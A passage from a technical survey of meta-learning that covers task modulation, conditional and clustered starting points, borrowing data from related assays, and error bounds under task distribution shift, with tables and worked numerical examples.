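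| Families of curves | Modulated, before gradient steps | Modulated, after gradient steps | Recurrent learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.421 | 0.336 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 1.923 | 0.444 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 2.166 | 0.868 | 0.898 |

The gradient steps reduced the error by 7%, 19% and 3%. Since plain MAML had errors between 1.085 and 1.668, most of the improvement came from reading the support set before adapting. Without its gradient steps, the modulated learner was far worse than the recurrent one, because its training loss measured only the result after those steps.

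Modulation also helped in the search for hidden goals, where the modulation network takes as input the movements and rewards that the initial policy collected. With four goal centres, the moving point's reward rose from −523 to −209, while a specialist reached −109. The ant robot's reward rose only from −953 to −904, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs.

The benefit on images was smaller and less reliable. With five datasets and one example per class, the modulated learner scored 49.06% in 2019, about five points above MAML. When Abdollahzadeh and colleagues reran the code, the lead was only 2.3 points. With five examples per class, the modulated learner scored below MAML on two modes (73.52% against 74.18%) and on three (64.21% against 66.51%). It also scored below MAML on the two sets of everyday photographs, miniImageNet and FC100, with one example (39.11% against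 40.53%) and with five (52.02% against 54.11%). Those two datasets differ little, so estimating the mode adds little information, and the extra network may overfit.

### Changing every weight

Abdollahzadeh and colleagues traced the weakness to the single scale per unit. In a convolutional network, channel $i$ of a layer's output comes from sliding a kernel $W_i$, a small block of weights, over the input $X$ and adding a bias $b_i$. Scaling and shifting the result gives

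$$\eta_i (W_i * X + b_i) + \gamma_i = (\eta_i W_i) * X + (\eta_i b_i + \gamma_i).$$

Modulation scales all the weights in a kernel by the same factor, which depends on the task. In the second layer of these image networks, each kernel has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights. If a kernel responds to vertical edges, modulation can strengthen or weaken that response, but it cannot make the kernel respond to horizontal edges. When tasks need different kernels, training therefore produces a shared kernel that is a compromise between them.

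The argument applies to single kernels. A whole network could reserve some channels for characters and others for photographs, and set the scales of the unused ones to zero. But the number of channels is limited, so each kind of task would still reduce the capacity left for the other.

Their remedy gives every weight its own adjustment:

$$\hat{W} = W \odot \big(1 + P(v)\big), \qquad \hat{b} = b + \Delta b(v),$$

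where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $P(v)$ is a matrix computed from the task's encoding $v$. If $P$ is zero, the kernel stays as it was, so the modulation network only has to learn departures from the shared weights.

For the second layer, which has 64 kernels, $P$ has 18,432 entries. Generating them from the 128 entries of $v$ with a single linear layer would take about 2.4 million weights. The method instead computes two short vectors and multiplies them, $P = p(v)\,q(v)^\top$. With 64 entries in $p$ and 288 in $q$, this takes only about 45,000 weights. Over the whole network, the factorization reduced the number of weights needed by a factor of 150, and accuracy also improved.

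This shortcut restricts how the kernels can change. With vectors of those lengths, kernel $i$ becomes $W_i \odot (1 + p_i\, q)$, so all kernels in the layer change in the same pattern $q$, by different amounts $p_i$. Scaling each kernel by one number is the special case in which all entries of $q$ are equal.

The method works with MAML and prototypical networks, and the gains were larger with prototypical networks. The table shows the accuracy of prototypical networks, in percent, on five-class tasks.

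| Datasets | Examples per class | No modulation | Scale and shift | Every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, FC100 | 1 | 43.05 | 43.57 | 44.40 |
| miniImageNet, FC100 | 5 | 57.70 | 56.03 | 59.31 |
| 2 modes | 1 | 69.55 | 70.60 | 73.69 |
| 2 modes | 5 | 75.12 | 75.72 | 79.82 |
| 3 modes | 1 | 58.14 | 59.62 | 62.08 |
| 3 modes | 5 | 66.84 | 67.51 | 70.03 |
| 5 modes | 1 | 49.31 | 51.75 | 56.72 |
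| 5 modes | 5 | 58.91 | 59.95 | 64.91 |

On five modes with one example, modulating every weight added 7.4 points to prototypical networks but only 3.1 to MAML. The team attributes the difference to gradients reaching the modulation network more easily from a prototypical network.

They also measured again how a step on one miniImageNet task changes the loss on an FC100 task. The new modulation lowered the share of harmful steps by 3 to 12 percentage points at all four checkpoints, but at least 60% of steps were still harmful. At the last checkpoint it also lowered the share of helpful steps, from 19% to 8%. The accuracy gains therefore support the method better than these measurements support the explanation that it prevents negative transfer.

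These scores come from small networks trained from scratch. Braccaioli and colleagues' 2025 transformer reached 88.9% on bird species with pretrained image features and no modulation. The tasks differ, but this result suggests that better features can matter more than a better way of adjusting a small network.

### A starting point computed from side information

Modulation networks are hard to analyse, but a linear version has guarantees. Denevi and colleagues, whose analysis of starting points appeared above, also propose an algorithm that learns the function from side information $s$ to a starting point. They restrict it to the form

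$$\tau(s) = B\,\Phi(s) + c,$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features of the side information, and training has to find the matrix $B$ and the vector $c$. If $B$ is zero, every task gets the same start $c$.

Training minimizes an average over tasks:

$$\min_{B,\,c}\; \mathbb{E}\; \min_{w}\Big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - B\,\Phi(s) - c\|^2\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the same penalized fit as before, with the start $\tau(s)$ in place of $\theta$. The bracket is jointly convex in $w$, $B$ and $c$, and minimizing over $w$ keeps it convex in $B$ and $c$. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. No method that trains a deep modulation network has this guarantee. The objective needs no query set, because it scores each start by how well the learner can fit the task's examples from it and how large a penalty that fit incurs.

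Suppose the learner fits a task from the start $\tau(s)$ and arrives at weights $\hat{w}$. The update, with step size $\gamma$, is

$$B \leftarrow B + \gamma\lambda\,(\hat{w} - \tau(s))\,\Phi(s)^\top, \qquad c \leftarrow c + \gamma\lambda\,(\hat{w} - \tau(s)).$$

In the earlier example on the line, the groups lie around $-5$ and $+5$. Let $\Phi(s)$ be $-1$ for the left group and $+1$ for the right one, let $\gamma\lambda = 0.1$, and begin with $B = c = 0$. A task from the right group ends at $\hat{w} = 4$, so $B$ and $c$ both rise to 0.4. The next task comes from the left group and starts at $-0.4 + 0.4 = 0$. It ends at $-4$, so $B$ rises to 0.8 and $c$ returns to 0. Over many tasks, the updates to $c$ cancel out and $B$ grows toward 5, so the starting point for each group approaches that group's centre.

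After $T$ training tasks, the expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{2RL\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{RL\sqrt{K^2+1}\;\|(B, c)\|}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $K$ is the largest possible length of $\Phi(s)$ and $\|(B,c)\|$ is the size of the function to be learned. The first term is the cost of a start at some distance from the task's solution, as before. The second is the cost of learning the function, and it is larger for a conditional start than for a common one. The extra cost can be small. In the example on the line, with five support examples per task, the bound for the conditional start is already the lower one at the fourth training task.

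The guarantee depends on the features because, if the best start is not a linear function of $\Phi(s)$, the learner has an additional error that more tasks do not remove. A *kernel* version of the algorithm, which can represent many more functions, may avoid this error, but it has no analysis yet. In a simulation of the circle example, a common start did no better than learning every task separately. Both conditional learners did much better, one with the true features of the circle and the other with random wave-shaped features chosen without knowledge of the circle.

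The theory also requires the side information to be independent of the support set, given the task. A learner that has only the support set must therefore use one part of it to choose the starting point and the other to adapt. With five points, both parts are very small. Vuorio and colleagues use all five points for both purposes, which the theory does not cover. The best values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ also depend on quantities that are unknown before training, and automatic tuning was still future work.

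In Denevi and colleagues' later work on representations, the learned matrix also sets the strength of the penalty, so there is one fewer hyperparameter to tune.

### Clusters and mixtures of starting points

A continuous adjustment lets every task have its own start, but similar tasks may then share too little. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchically Structured Meta-learning*, try to keep the sharing by sorting tasks into clusters. A recurrent network encodes the support set as a vector $g$, and training also requires that the examples can be reconstructed from the encoding. The task then belongs to cluster $k$, with centre $c_k$, to the degree

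$$p_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|g - c_k\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\|g - c_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and two centres at distances 1 and 2, the degrees are 82% and 18%. A second level groups the clusters into fewer, broader ones in the same way, producing a vector $h$. A layer then turns $g$ and $h$ into a gate $o$ with entries between 0 and 1. The task's starting parameters are $\theta \odot o$, and ordinary gradient steps follow.

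The gate's entries lie between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a shared starting weight or switch it off, but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. The clusters therefore do not have fully separate starting points. Yao and colleagues argue that their method has a tighter error bound than MAML, but the proof shows only that some adjustment of the start would fit a new task's examples at least as well, not that training finds this adjustment.

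They tested the method on curves from four families: sine waves, lines, quadratics and cubics. With five points, the error was 0.856, against 1.096 for the modulated learner of Vuorio and colleagues and 2.205 for MAML. With ten points, the errors were 0.161, 0.256 and 0.761, in the same order. The clusters followed the shapes of the curves more than their families. For example, a nearly straight quadratic belonged partly to the same cluster as rising lines.

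The method averaged 49.35% accuracy on images of birds, textures, aircraft and fungi, with five classes and one example per class, compared with 46.50% for the modulated learner and 44.77% for MAML. Each dataset mainly activated its own cluster. On miniImageNet alone, where the tasks have no obvious groups, the method only matched other gradient-based learners.

Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks*, keep several complete starting points, $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(L)}$. They need no encoder, because the learner tries each start:

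1. Take a few gradient steps on the support set from every start.
2. Measure how well each adapted network fits the support set.
3. Turn these fits into weights $r_\ell$ that add up to one, which estimate the probability that the task belongs to component $\ell$.
4. Update each start with the gradient of the query loss, multiplied by its weight.

If two adapted networks have losses of 2 and 5 on the support set, summed over the examples, their weights are 95% and 5%. A starting point that already suits the task gets most of the update and becomes more specialized. This resembles the Bayesian calculation in the previous section, except that each component's fit is measured after adaptation, on the same examples used to adapt it. Several adapted networks may therefore fit a few points about equally well even if only one of them predicts new points correctly. With five components, the method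 also needs five sets of parameters and five adaptations per task.

In *Task similarity aware meta learning*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2021) first analyzed theoretically why MAML adapts quickly, then used the similarity between tasks to improve it. They reported faster adaptation and better few-shot classification than with MAML.

### How many clusters to use

All methods with explicit clusters must determine how many to use. Too few clusters force tasks that need different initializations to share one, while too many split up similar tasks and leave fewer for learning each initialization.

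Yao and colleagues tried cluster hierarchies of several sizes on the four image datasets. Average accuracy was 47.65% with two clusters at the lowest level, 49.35% with four, 48.45% with six and 49.08% with eight. Only the drop at two stands out, since the uncertainty on each dataset was about 1.4 points. Four clusters gave the highest average, but four was also the number of datasets, which an experimenter usually does not know in advance.

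Jerfel and colleagues found no clear pattern on miniImageNet either. With one example per class, MAML scored 48.70%, and mixtures with two, three, four and five components scored 49.60%, 51.20%, 50.49% and 51.46%. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so these results hardly distinguish the mixtures. The dataset has no marked groups, which makes it a poor test of how many components are needed.

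Both teams also let the number of clusters grow during training. Yao and colleagues compare the average loss over recent tasks with the average over earlier tasks, and add clusters if it has risen by more than a chosen factor. In a test where new families of curves appeared partway through training, adding clusters this way did better than fixing the number at two or ten. The ten fixed clusters tended to overfit and get stuck early.

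Jerfel and colleagues use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new cluster. After $n$ tasks, the next task has these prior probabilities:

$$p(\text{cluster } \ell) = \frac{n_\ell}{n + \zeta}, \qquad p(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\zeta}{n + \zeta},$$

where $n_\ell$ is the number of tasks already in cluster $\ell$ and $\zeta$ is a positive constant. With 40 tasks in one cluster, 20 in another and $\zeta = 4$, the probabilities are 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The learner multiplies them by how well each adapted network fits the task. It creates the new cluster if that cluster's share passes a threshold.

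Choosing the constant $\zeta$ then largely replaces choosing the number of clusters, because the prior expects about $\zeta \ln n$ clusters for $n$ tasks. With $\zeta = 4$, the value used for images, and 60,000 tasks, that is about 44 clusters.

The process also needed changes to work with neural networks. Suppose all 60,000 tasks so far are in one cluster. A new cluster must then fit a task better by $\ln(60{,}000/4) \approx 9.6$ in log-likelihood. In a task with five classes and one example each, going from guessing to a perfect fit on the support set gains only $5 \ln 5 \approx 8.0$, so no such task could open a new cluster. Jerfel and colleagues therefore count only the tasks in a recent window and multiply the logarithm of the count by a coefficient that needs tuning. They also wait after adding a cluster before adding another, so that the new one has time to specialize. The user no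 longer sets the number of clusters but has to set $\zeta$, the length of the window, the coefficient, the threshold and the waiting time.

With these settings, the method detected changes in the training tasks without any signal. It trained on polynomials for 4,000 iterations, then on sine waves for 3,000, then on sawtooth waves, and it opened a new cluster at or soon after each change. A similar test used miniImageNet images with a blur filter, then a night filter, then a pencil filter. Mixtures with a fixed number of components did better than the growing mixture on each filter while training on it, but forgot earlier filters faster. At the end of training, the growing mixture did better on the first two filters.

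### Borrowing data from related tasks

Transformers that learn from examples in their input do not need a list of modes, but a small support set may not be enough to identify the task. *Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning Under Assay Heterogeneity* (Kmicikiewicz, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding data from related tasks to the input. Each task is an *assay*, a laboratory test of how strongly chemical compounds act on a biological target such as a protein. Assays often have only a few measurements and differ in their targets, conditions and protocols.

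They first measured how much such differences hurt predictions. They made artificial tasks from real data on kinases, a large group of enzymes, and trained seven methods on 5,000 tasks from one subfamily. Then they added 5,000 more tasks, either from the same subfamily, from more distant kinases of the same type, or from kinases of other types. The test tasks always came from the original subfamily. Across the seven methods and four support-set sizes, adding tasks from the same subfamily improved predictions in 25 of 28 cases. Adding tasks from more distant kinases of the same type worsened predictions in 24 cases, and adding tasks from other types worsened them in 26.

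The MetaHeta method takes the support set, the compounds to predict, and data from up to five related assays, with at most 512 measurements each. One way to find related assays is to use a language model to turn each assay's written description into a vector, then select the assays whose vectors are similar enough to that of the new one.

The network is a transformer, in which *attention* compares every input with every other. With 2,560 measurements from related assays, this would take about 6.6 million comparisons per layer. For the related data, MetaHeta therefore uses an approximation that needs less computation, and it keeps exact attention for the support set. Each layer uses the related data to update the representation of the support set, then uses the support set to update the representations of the compounds to predict. The network predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution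 for each compound without taking any gradient steps.

The theoretical case for the extra data uses the Bayesian account. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of a learner that knows the task's mode $m$, and let $S_{\text{aux}}$ be data from other tasks in that mode. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m(y \mid x, S)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, S, S_{\text{aux}})\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m(y \mid x, S)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, S)\big).$$

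On average, the extra data bring the prediction closer to that of a learner that knows the mode. In the earlier example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) fitted both $y = x$ and $y = x^2$. A related task from the same mode that contained the point (−1, 1) would have ruled out $y = x$. The inequality holds when prediction is exactly Bayesian and the extra data come from the same mode. A trained network with imperfect descriptions can only approximate these conditions.

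The table shows results on FS-Mol, a benchmark of real assays. Scores are given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in activity that a method explains, and a negative value means the method did worse than a constant guess. ST-MAML is a version of MAML designed for varied tasks, TabPFNv3 is a 2026 transformer trained for general tabular data, and ADKF-IFT combines learned features with a separate statistical model for each task. Frequent Hitters pools all training assays and ignores the support set.

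| Method | 4 measurements | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −0.214 | −0.022 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| ST-MAML | −0.048 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| TabPFNv3 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| Frequent Hitters | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.131 |
| ADKF-IFT | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.265 |
| MetaHeta | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.187 | 0.228 |

MetaHeta was the only method that beat Frequent Hitters at every support set size, but it explained less than a quarter of the variation even with 32 measurements. With four measurements, it scored 0.129 with a standard error of 0.028, so its lead over Frequent Hitters is uncertain. ADKF-IFT overtook MetaHeta at 32 measurements, which is consistent with the idea that related data matter most when the support set is small.

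The gain depended on using the right related assays. When Kmicikiewicz and colleagues shuffled the related data between assays, the score with four measurements fell from 0.129 to −0.256. When they accepted only assays with very similar descriptions, it fell from 0.129 to 0.098, because many assays then had no related data. Using one related assay gave most of the gain in $R^2$ but made prediction about 2.4 times slower.

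They also simulated a search for active compounds in each of eight assays from another database, starting from four weakly active compounds. Only MetaHeta found a compound in the top 5% in every assay.

### What the methods need in order to work

To adjust to a task's mode, all of these methods need evidence of which mode it is. Modulation, clustering and mixtures of starts take that evidence from the support set, so an ambiguous support set leads to the wrong adjustment or a blend of several. Modulation cannot revise its estimate afterwards, because the gradient steps change only the shared parameters and leave the scales and shifts fixed. Side information and related assays can resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to supply them, and the results with shuffled assays show how much harm the wrong ones do.

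Some confusion between modes is harmless, such as mistaking a nearly flat sine wave for a line. Vuorio and colleagues' modulation network produced overlapping encodings for lines, V-shaped curves and hyperbolic tangents, but many of these curves look alike under the added noise.

The adjustment must also be learned in training, and an encoder learns which scales or gates to produce only for the kinds of task it has trained on. In the method of Yao and colleagues, a task's degrees of membership in the clusters always add up to one, so a task of an unknown kind goes to the nearest known clusters, however far away they are. A mixture that can add clusters does not solve this at meta-test, when a new kind of task may appear only once. In the image experiments of Jerfel and colleagues, a new cluster trained for 1,000 iterations of four tasks each before the method considered adding another.

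Two experiments tested kinds of task that were absent from training. Yao and colleagues trained on three of their four image datasets and tested on the fourth, and their method scored best of the methods compared. All four datasets contain photographs, though, so features from three probably carry over to the fourth. Kmicikiewicz and colleagues tested MetaHeta on a kinase subfamily absent from training, but gave it related data from a sister subfamily that was present. With four measurements, MetaHeta reached 50% of the $R^2$ of a predictor that knew the true function, compared with 12% for the best rival. With 32 measurements, MetaHeta reached 33% and the best rival 32%.

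## How error grows when new tasks come from a different distribution

A meta-learner trains on tasks from one distribution and has to work on tasks from another, which may differ. Write $\ell_T(\omega)$ for its expected query loss on task $T$ after adaptation. Meta-training lowers the average of this loss over $p_{\text{tr}}$, while the user cares about the average over $p_{\text{te}}$:

$$R_{\text{tr}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p_{\text{tr}}}\,\ell_T(\omega), \qquad R_{\text{te}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p_{\text{te}}}\,\ell_T(\omega).$$

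Sun, Tanaka and Iwata (2024) point out in *Meta-Learning under Task Shift* that the average loss over meta-training tasks equals the average loss over meta-test tasks, $R_{\text{te}}$, if the two task distributions are equal, so lowering one lowers the other. Under task shift, the averages give different weights to the same losses, so lowering one need not lower the other. Training can improve common tasks at the expense of rare ones, and $R_{\text{te}}$ then rises if those rare tasks are common at meta-test.

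In the earlier example on the line, the solutions cluster in modes around $-5$ and $+5$, each with standard deviation 1. If 90% of training tasks are in the mode around $-5$, the best common start is $-4$, and its mean squared distance to the solutions rises from 10 to 74 when the proportions reverse at meta-test. A learner that started at 0 would have a distance of 26 under either mixture, so it would do better than the trained one after the reversal.

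For a common start and tasks of equal curvature, the meta-test error has a simple form. Let $\mu_{\text{tr}}$ and $\mu_{\text{te}}$ be the average solutions in the two distributions. The best start for training is $\mu_{\text{tr}}$, and its mean squared distance at meta-test is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{te}}(w_T) + (\mu_{\text{tr}} - \mu_{\text{te}})^2.$$

With reversed proportions, the error is $10 + 8^2 = 74$. A learner trained on the reversed mixture would start at $+4$ and have an error of 10. The extra 64 comes entirely from starting in the wrong place, because the reversed mixture contains no new kind of task.

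### Four kinds of shift

The task distribution can shift in four ways: the proportions of the modes can change, the modes can move, the test distribution can be narrower than the training distribution, or the test tasks can fall outside the support of the training distribution. The table compares these shifts on the line. To give the modes clear edges, suppose the solutions in each are spread evenly, reaching about 1.7 to either side of the centre. One learner always starts at $-4$. The other can tell which training mode is nearest and starts at its centre.

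| Shift | Meta-test tasks | Common start | Start at nearest training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% around −5, 10% around +5 | 10 | 1 |
| New proportions | 10% around −5, 90% around +5 | 74 | 1 |
| Moved modes | 90% around −2, 10% around +8 | 19 | 10 |
| Narrower | all around −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Narrower | all around +5 | 82 | 1 |
| Unsupported | all around −1 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Unsupported | all around +15 | 362 | 101 |

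When new tasks come from the same modes in different proportions, error can grow for a learner that compromises between modes. A learner that always identifies the mode correctly would be unaffected, but one that has to infer it from a few examples would lose some accuracy, because its prior comes from the training proportions.

A narrower test distribution can raise or lower the error. The shared initialization has a lower error than in training if only the favoured mode remains, and a much higher error if only the rare mode remains.

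When the modes move, a learner can identify a task's mode and still make errors, because the centres it learned in training are out of date. If a mode moves so far that it no longer overlaps its old position, all its tasks fall outside the support of the training distribution.

A task from outside the training distribution is not always harder than a familiar one. Tasks around $-1$ had zero probability in training, but the common start has the same error on them as on the training tasks, while the learner that relies on the known modes does worse. Tasks around $+15$ are far from everything in training, and both learners fail on them. How much the error grows depends on what the learner does outside its training range. For example, a learner trained on lines and quadratics confidently predicted 2 for a cubic whose true value was 8.

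### A bound for one new task

Theoretical work tries to limit the damage in terms of a distance between training and test tasks. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, do this for MAML trained on $m$ tasks and tested on a new one. They use the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

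$$\|P - Q\|_{\text{TV}} = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. Let $F_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the expected loss on the new task after one gradient step from $\theta$, and $\bar F(\theta)$ the average of the same quantity over the training tasks. The bound uses two distances. The first, $d_{\text{avg}}$, is the average distance from the new task's data to the data of each training task. The second, $d_{\text{mix}}$, is the distance from the new task's data to an equal mixture of all the training tasks' data. Then

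$$\big|F_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \bar F(\theta)\big| \;\le\; M\,d_{\text{mix}} + 2\alpha G^2\,\big(d_{\text{mix}} + 2\,d_{\text{avg}}\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the inner step size, $G$ is the largest length of any gradient, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The analysis also assumes that the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction (strong convexity), which rules out ordinary neural networks.

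A new task changes both the query examples and the support examples. New query examples change the loss directly, by at most $M$ times the distance between the tasks. New support examples change the adapted parameters. To bound that change, Fallah and colleagues pair each support example from the new task with one from an old task, so that the two differ with the lowest possible probability, which equals the distance. A differing pair changes its gradient by at most $2G$, so the expected change in the average gradient is at most $2G$ times the distance, however many support examples there are.

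Let $D$ be the right-hand side. If a starting point's average loss on the training tasks is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its loss on the new task is within $\epsilon + 2D$ of the best possible for that task. More training data reduces $\epsilon$ roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of training examples, but leaves $D$ unchanged.

Total variation distance quickly approaches its maximum as tasks move apart, which makes the bound less informative. Suppose each data point is a reading of the task's solution with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The distance between tasks at $-5$ and $-4$ is 0.38, but between $-5$ and $+5$ it is already above 0.99999, and it hardly changes if the second task moves to $+15$. When all the distances are close to 1, $D$ is larger than $M$, so the bound allows any loss. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the support set, so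 it can't be used to estimate how much a larger set would help with the new task.

$D$ isn't zero even for a task that was in training. If there are two training tasks whose data never overlap, and the new task is identical to one of them, then $D = M/2 + 3\alpha G^2$. This is reasonable, since the loss on one task can be far from the average over both, but it means that a large $D$ isn't evidence of task shift.

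### Bounds from information theory

Jose, Simeone and Durisi took a different approach to the same problem. In *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020), they compare whole populations of tasks instead of single ones. Their example is a health application that trains on one group of users and serves another, where common health profiles may be rare and rare ones common. They bound the gap between training loss and meta-test loss with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

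$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\Big],$$

where $P$ describes the training data and $Q$ the test data.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound of this kind that separates the sources of error. It assumes that the loss is *σ-sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies with $\sigma = 1/2$. For $m$ training tasks with $n$ examples each, the gap is at most

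$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\mu)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(\theta; Z)}{mn}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^m I(W_i; Z_i \mid \theta)}{mn}}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $\mu$ are the distributions of training and test examples. The *mutual information* $I(\theta; Z)$ measures how much the shared parameters $\theta$ reveal about the training data $Z$. The last term contains the same quantity for each task's adapted parameters $W_i$.

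More training tasks can shrink the middle term. The last term sums a contribution from every task, so it shrinks mainly with more examples per task. No amount of training data reduces the divergence. This form of the bound idealizes all examples as independent draws from $\tau$ or $\mu$, but examples from the same task share its solution.

For the reversed proportions, if every example reveals its mode, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$, which contributes 0.94 to the bound for a loss between 0 and 1. The average loss can change by up to 0.8, because 80% of the probability has moved from one mode to the other, so the bound is fairly close.

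The bound is much less useful when the test distribution is narrower. If only the mode around $-5$ remains, the average loss can change by at most 0.1, since a tenth of the training tasks have disappeared. But the divergence is infinite, because training included data that never occur at meta-test. Adding new kinds of task at meta-test increases the divergence less. If half of the meta-test data come from the training distribution and half from new tasks, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the corresponding term in the bound is 0.59.

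Liu therefore gives a separate bound for training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a few of them. Imagine drawing two datasets for each place in the training set and tossing a coin to decide which one the learner trains on. If the learner's losses on the two datasets reveal the result of the toss, it has fitted its training data too closely. Let $U_i$ be the result of toss $i$, and let $f_i$ be the difference between the two losses, counting only datasets from the target task. If $m_{\text{target}}$ of the training tasks are of the target kind, the gap is at most the average of

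$$\frac{1}{m_{\text{target}}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(f_i; U_i \mid Z)}{n}}.$$

A coin toss carries at most one bit, so no term can be infinite.

Liu concludes that adding unrelated training tasks may make this bound worse, because $m$ grows while $m_{\text{target}}$ stays the same. But if neither dataset in a pair comes from the target task, $f_i$ is always zero and the pair adds nothing to the sum. Unrelated tasks can therefore worsen the bound only by changing how closely the learner fits the related ones.

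The bound also limits only the gap between error on training tasks and error on new ones, so it can miss large errors caused by compromise between modes. On the line, the common start at $-4$ has an error of about 82 on tasks around $+5$, whether or not those tasks were in training, so the gap is close to zero.

### An experiment on broad and narrow training

Measuring how much a shift raises error requires fixing the test tasks and varying the training tasks. *A Channel Coding Benchmark for Meta-Learning* (Li, Bohdal and colleagues, 2021) does this with radio-like signals. A sender adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after noise has corrupted the signal. Each task is a channel with its own noise, and the learner adapts a decoder to it from a few known messages. The researchers generated the noise for most channels themselves, whereas nobody controls the process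 that generates photographs. They could therefore estimate the shift between two sets of tasks as the divergence between the signals those tasks produce, summed over both directions.

Researchers trained eleven meta-learners in three ways: on noise settings close to the test settings, on a wider range of the same type of noise, or on all four artificial noise types together. Widening the range made no visible difference to the error, although the plots use a logarithmic scale, which can hide small differences. Mixing all four types visibly raised the error for two of the test types, bursts of interference and echoes from multiple signal paths.

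Besides absolute error, broad training can be judged by how far meta-learners outperform an ordinary decoder trained on all the tasks together without adaptation. This lead could grow as the training tasks became more diverse. Both results match the example on the line, where broad training moves the starting point farther from any one mode but makes adaptation more valuable. All the learners used the same step sizes and two inner steps, so some of the loss from mixing may come from settings that suited some types of noise better than others.

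### A distance that measures how far tasks have moved

A separate team, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, uses a distance that keeps growing after two tasks stop overlapping. The *Wasserstein distance* $W_1(\rho, \rho')$ between two tasks is the least average distance over which one would have to move the data points of one to reproduce the other. The *lifted* version applies the same idea one level up. It pairs training tasks with test tasks as cheaply as possible and averages the distances within the pairs:

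$$\mathbb{W}_1(p_{\text{tr}}, p_{\text{te}}) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\rho, \rho') \sim \pi}\, W_1(\rho, \rho'),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the two distributions.

For tasks on the line, if every example shows the task's solution exactly, the distance between two tasks is the distance between their solutions. The table gives the distances between the training tasks and each set of test tasks, and the change in the common start's error from its training value of 10.

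| Meta-test tasks | Lifted Wasserstein distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% around −5, 90% around +5 | 8 | 1.76 | +64 |
| 90% around −2, 10% around +8 | 3 | infinite | +9 |
| all around −5 | 1 | infinite | −8 |
| all around +5 | 9 | infinite | +72 |
| all around −1 | 3.9 | infinite | 0 |
| all around +15 | 19 | infinite | +352 |

The Wasserstein distance separates small moves from large ones, but it doesn't fix the error or even the direction in which it changes.

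Liu and colleagues prove that for a learner that reads its examples as input,

$$|R_{\text{tr}} - R_{\text{te}}| \le C\; \mathbb{W}_1(p_{\text{tr}}, p_{\text{te}}), \qquad C = L_\ell\big(L_f + \sqrt{2}\max\{1, L_f\}\big).$$

$L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction and the answer. $L_f$ limits how fast the prediction can change with the support set and the query. If the data also lie in a bounded region, the error can grow at most in proportion to the distance.

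They show that a transformer with fixed weights has a finite $L_f$, but they don't calculate it. Their proof multiplies the constants for successive layers. If each of 12 layers could double a small difference in the support set, the product would be 4,096, and the bound would be too loose to be informative about any realistic shift. $L_f$ is also large for a learner that identifies modes sharply, because one extra example can switch its prediction from a line to a quadratic.

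For a learner trained on $m$ tasks with $n$ examples each and tested with $k$ examples, they bound the excess error over the best predictor for the test distribution, up to a constant, by

$$m^{-1/s} + n^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + n^{-1} + 2C\;\mathbb{W}_1(p_{\text{tr}}, p_{\text{te}}),$$

where $s$ measures the complexity of the task distribution and $d$ is the number of input and output dimensions. With 20 inputs and one output, halving the term $k^{-1/d}$ takes $2^{21}$, or about two million, times as many test examples. They obtain better rates when the data lie near a surface of low dimension. In their experiments, transformers trained on noise-free linear functions still came close to least squares on noisy labels for most support-set sizes, but the team did not compare errors with the distance.

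### When error cannot be avoided

All of these results are upper bounds, and the error may not increase even when the bound is large, as with the tasks around $-1$. A lower bound is needed to show that some error is unavoidable. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error of the best possible learner on its worst problem.

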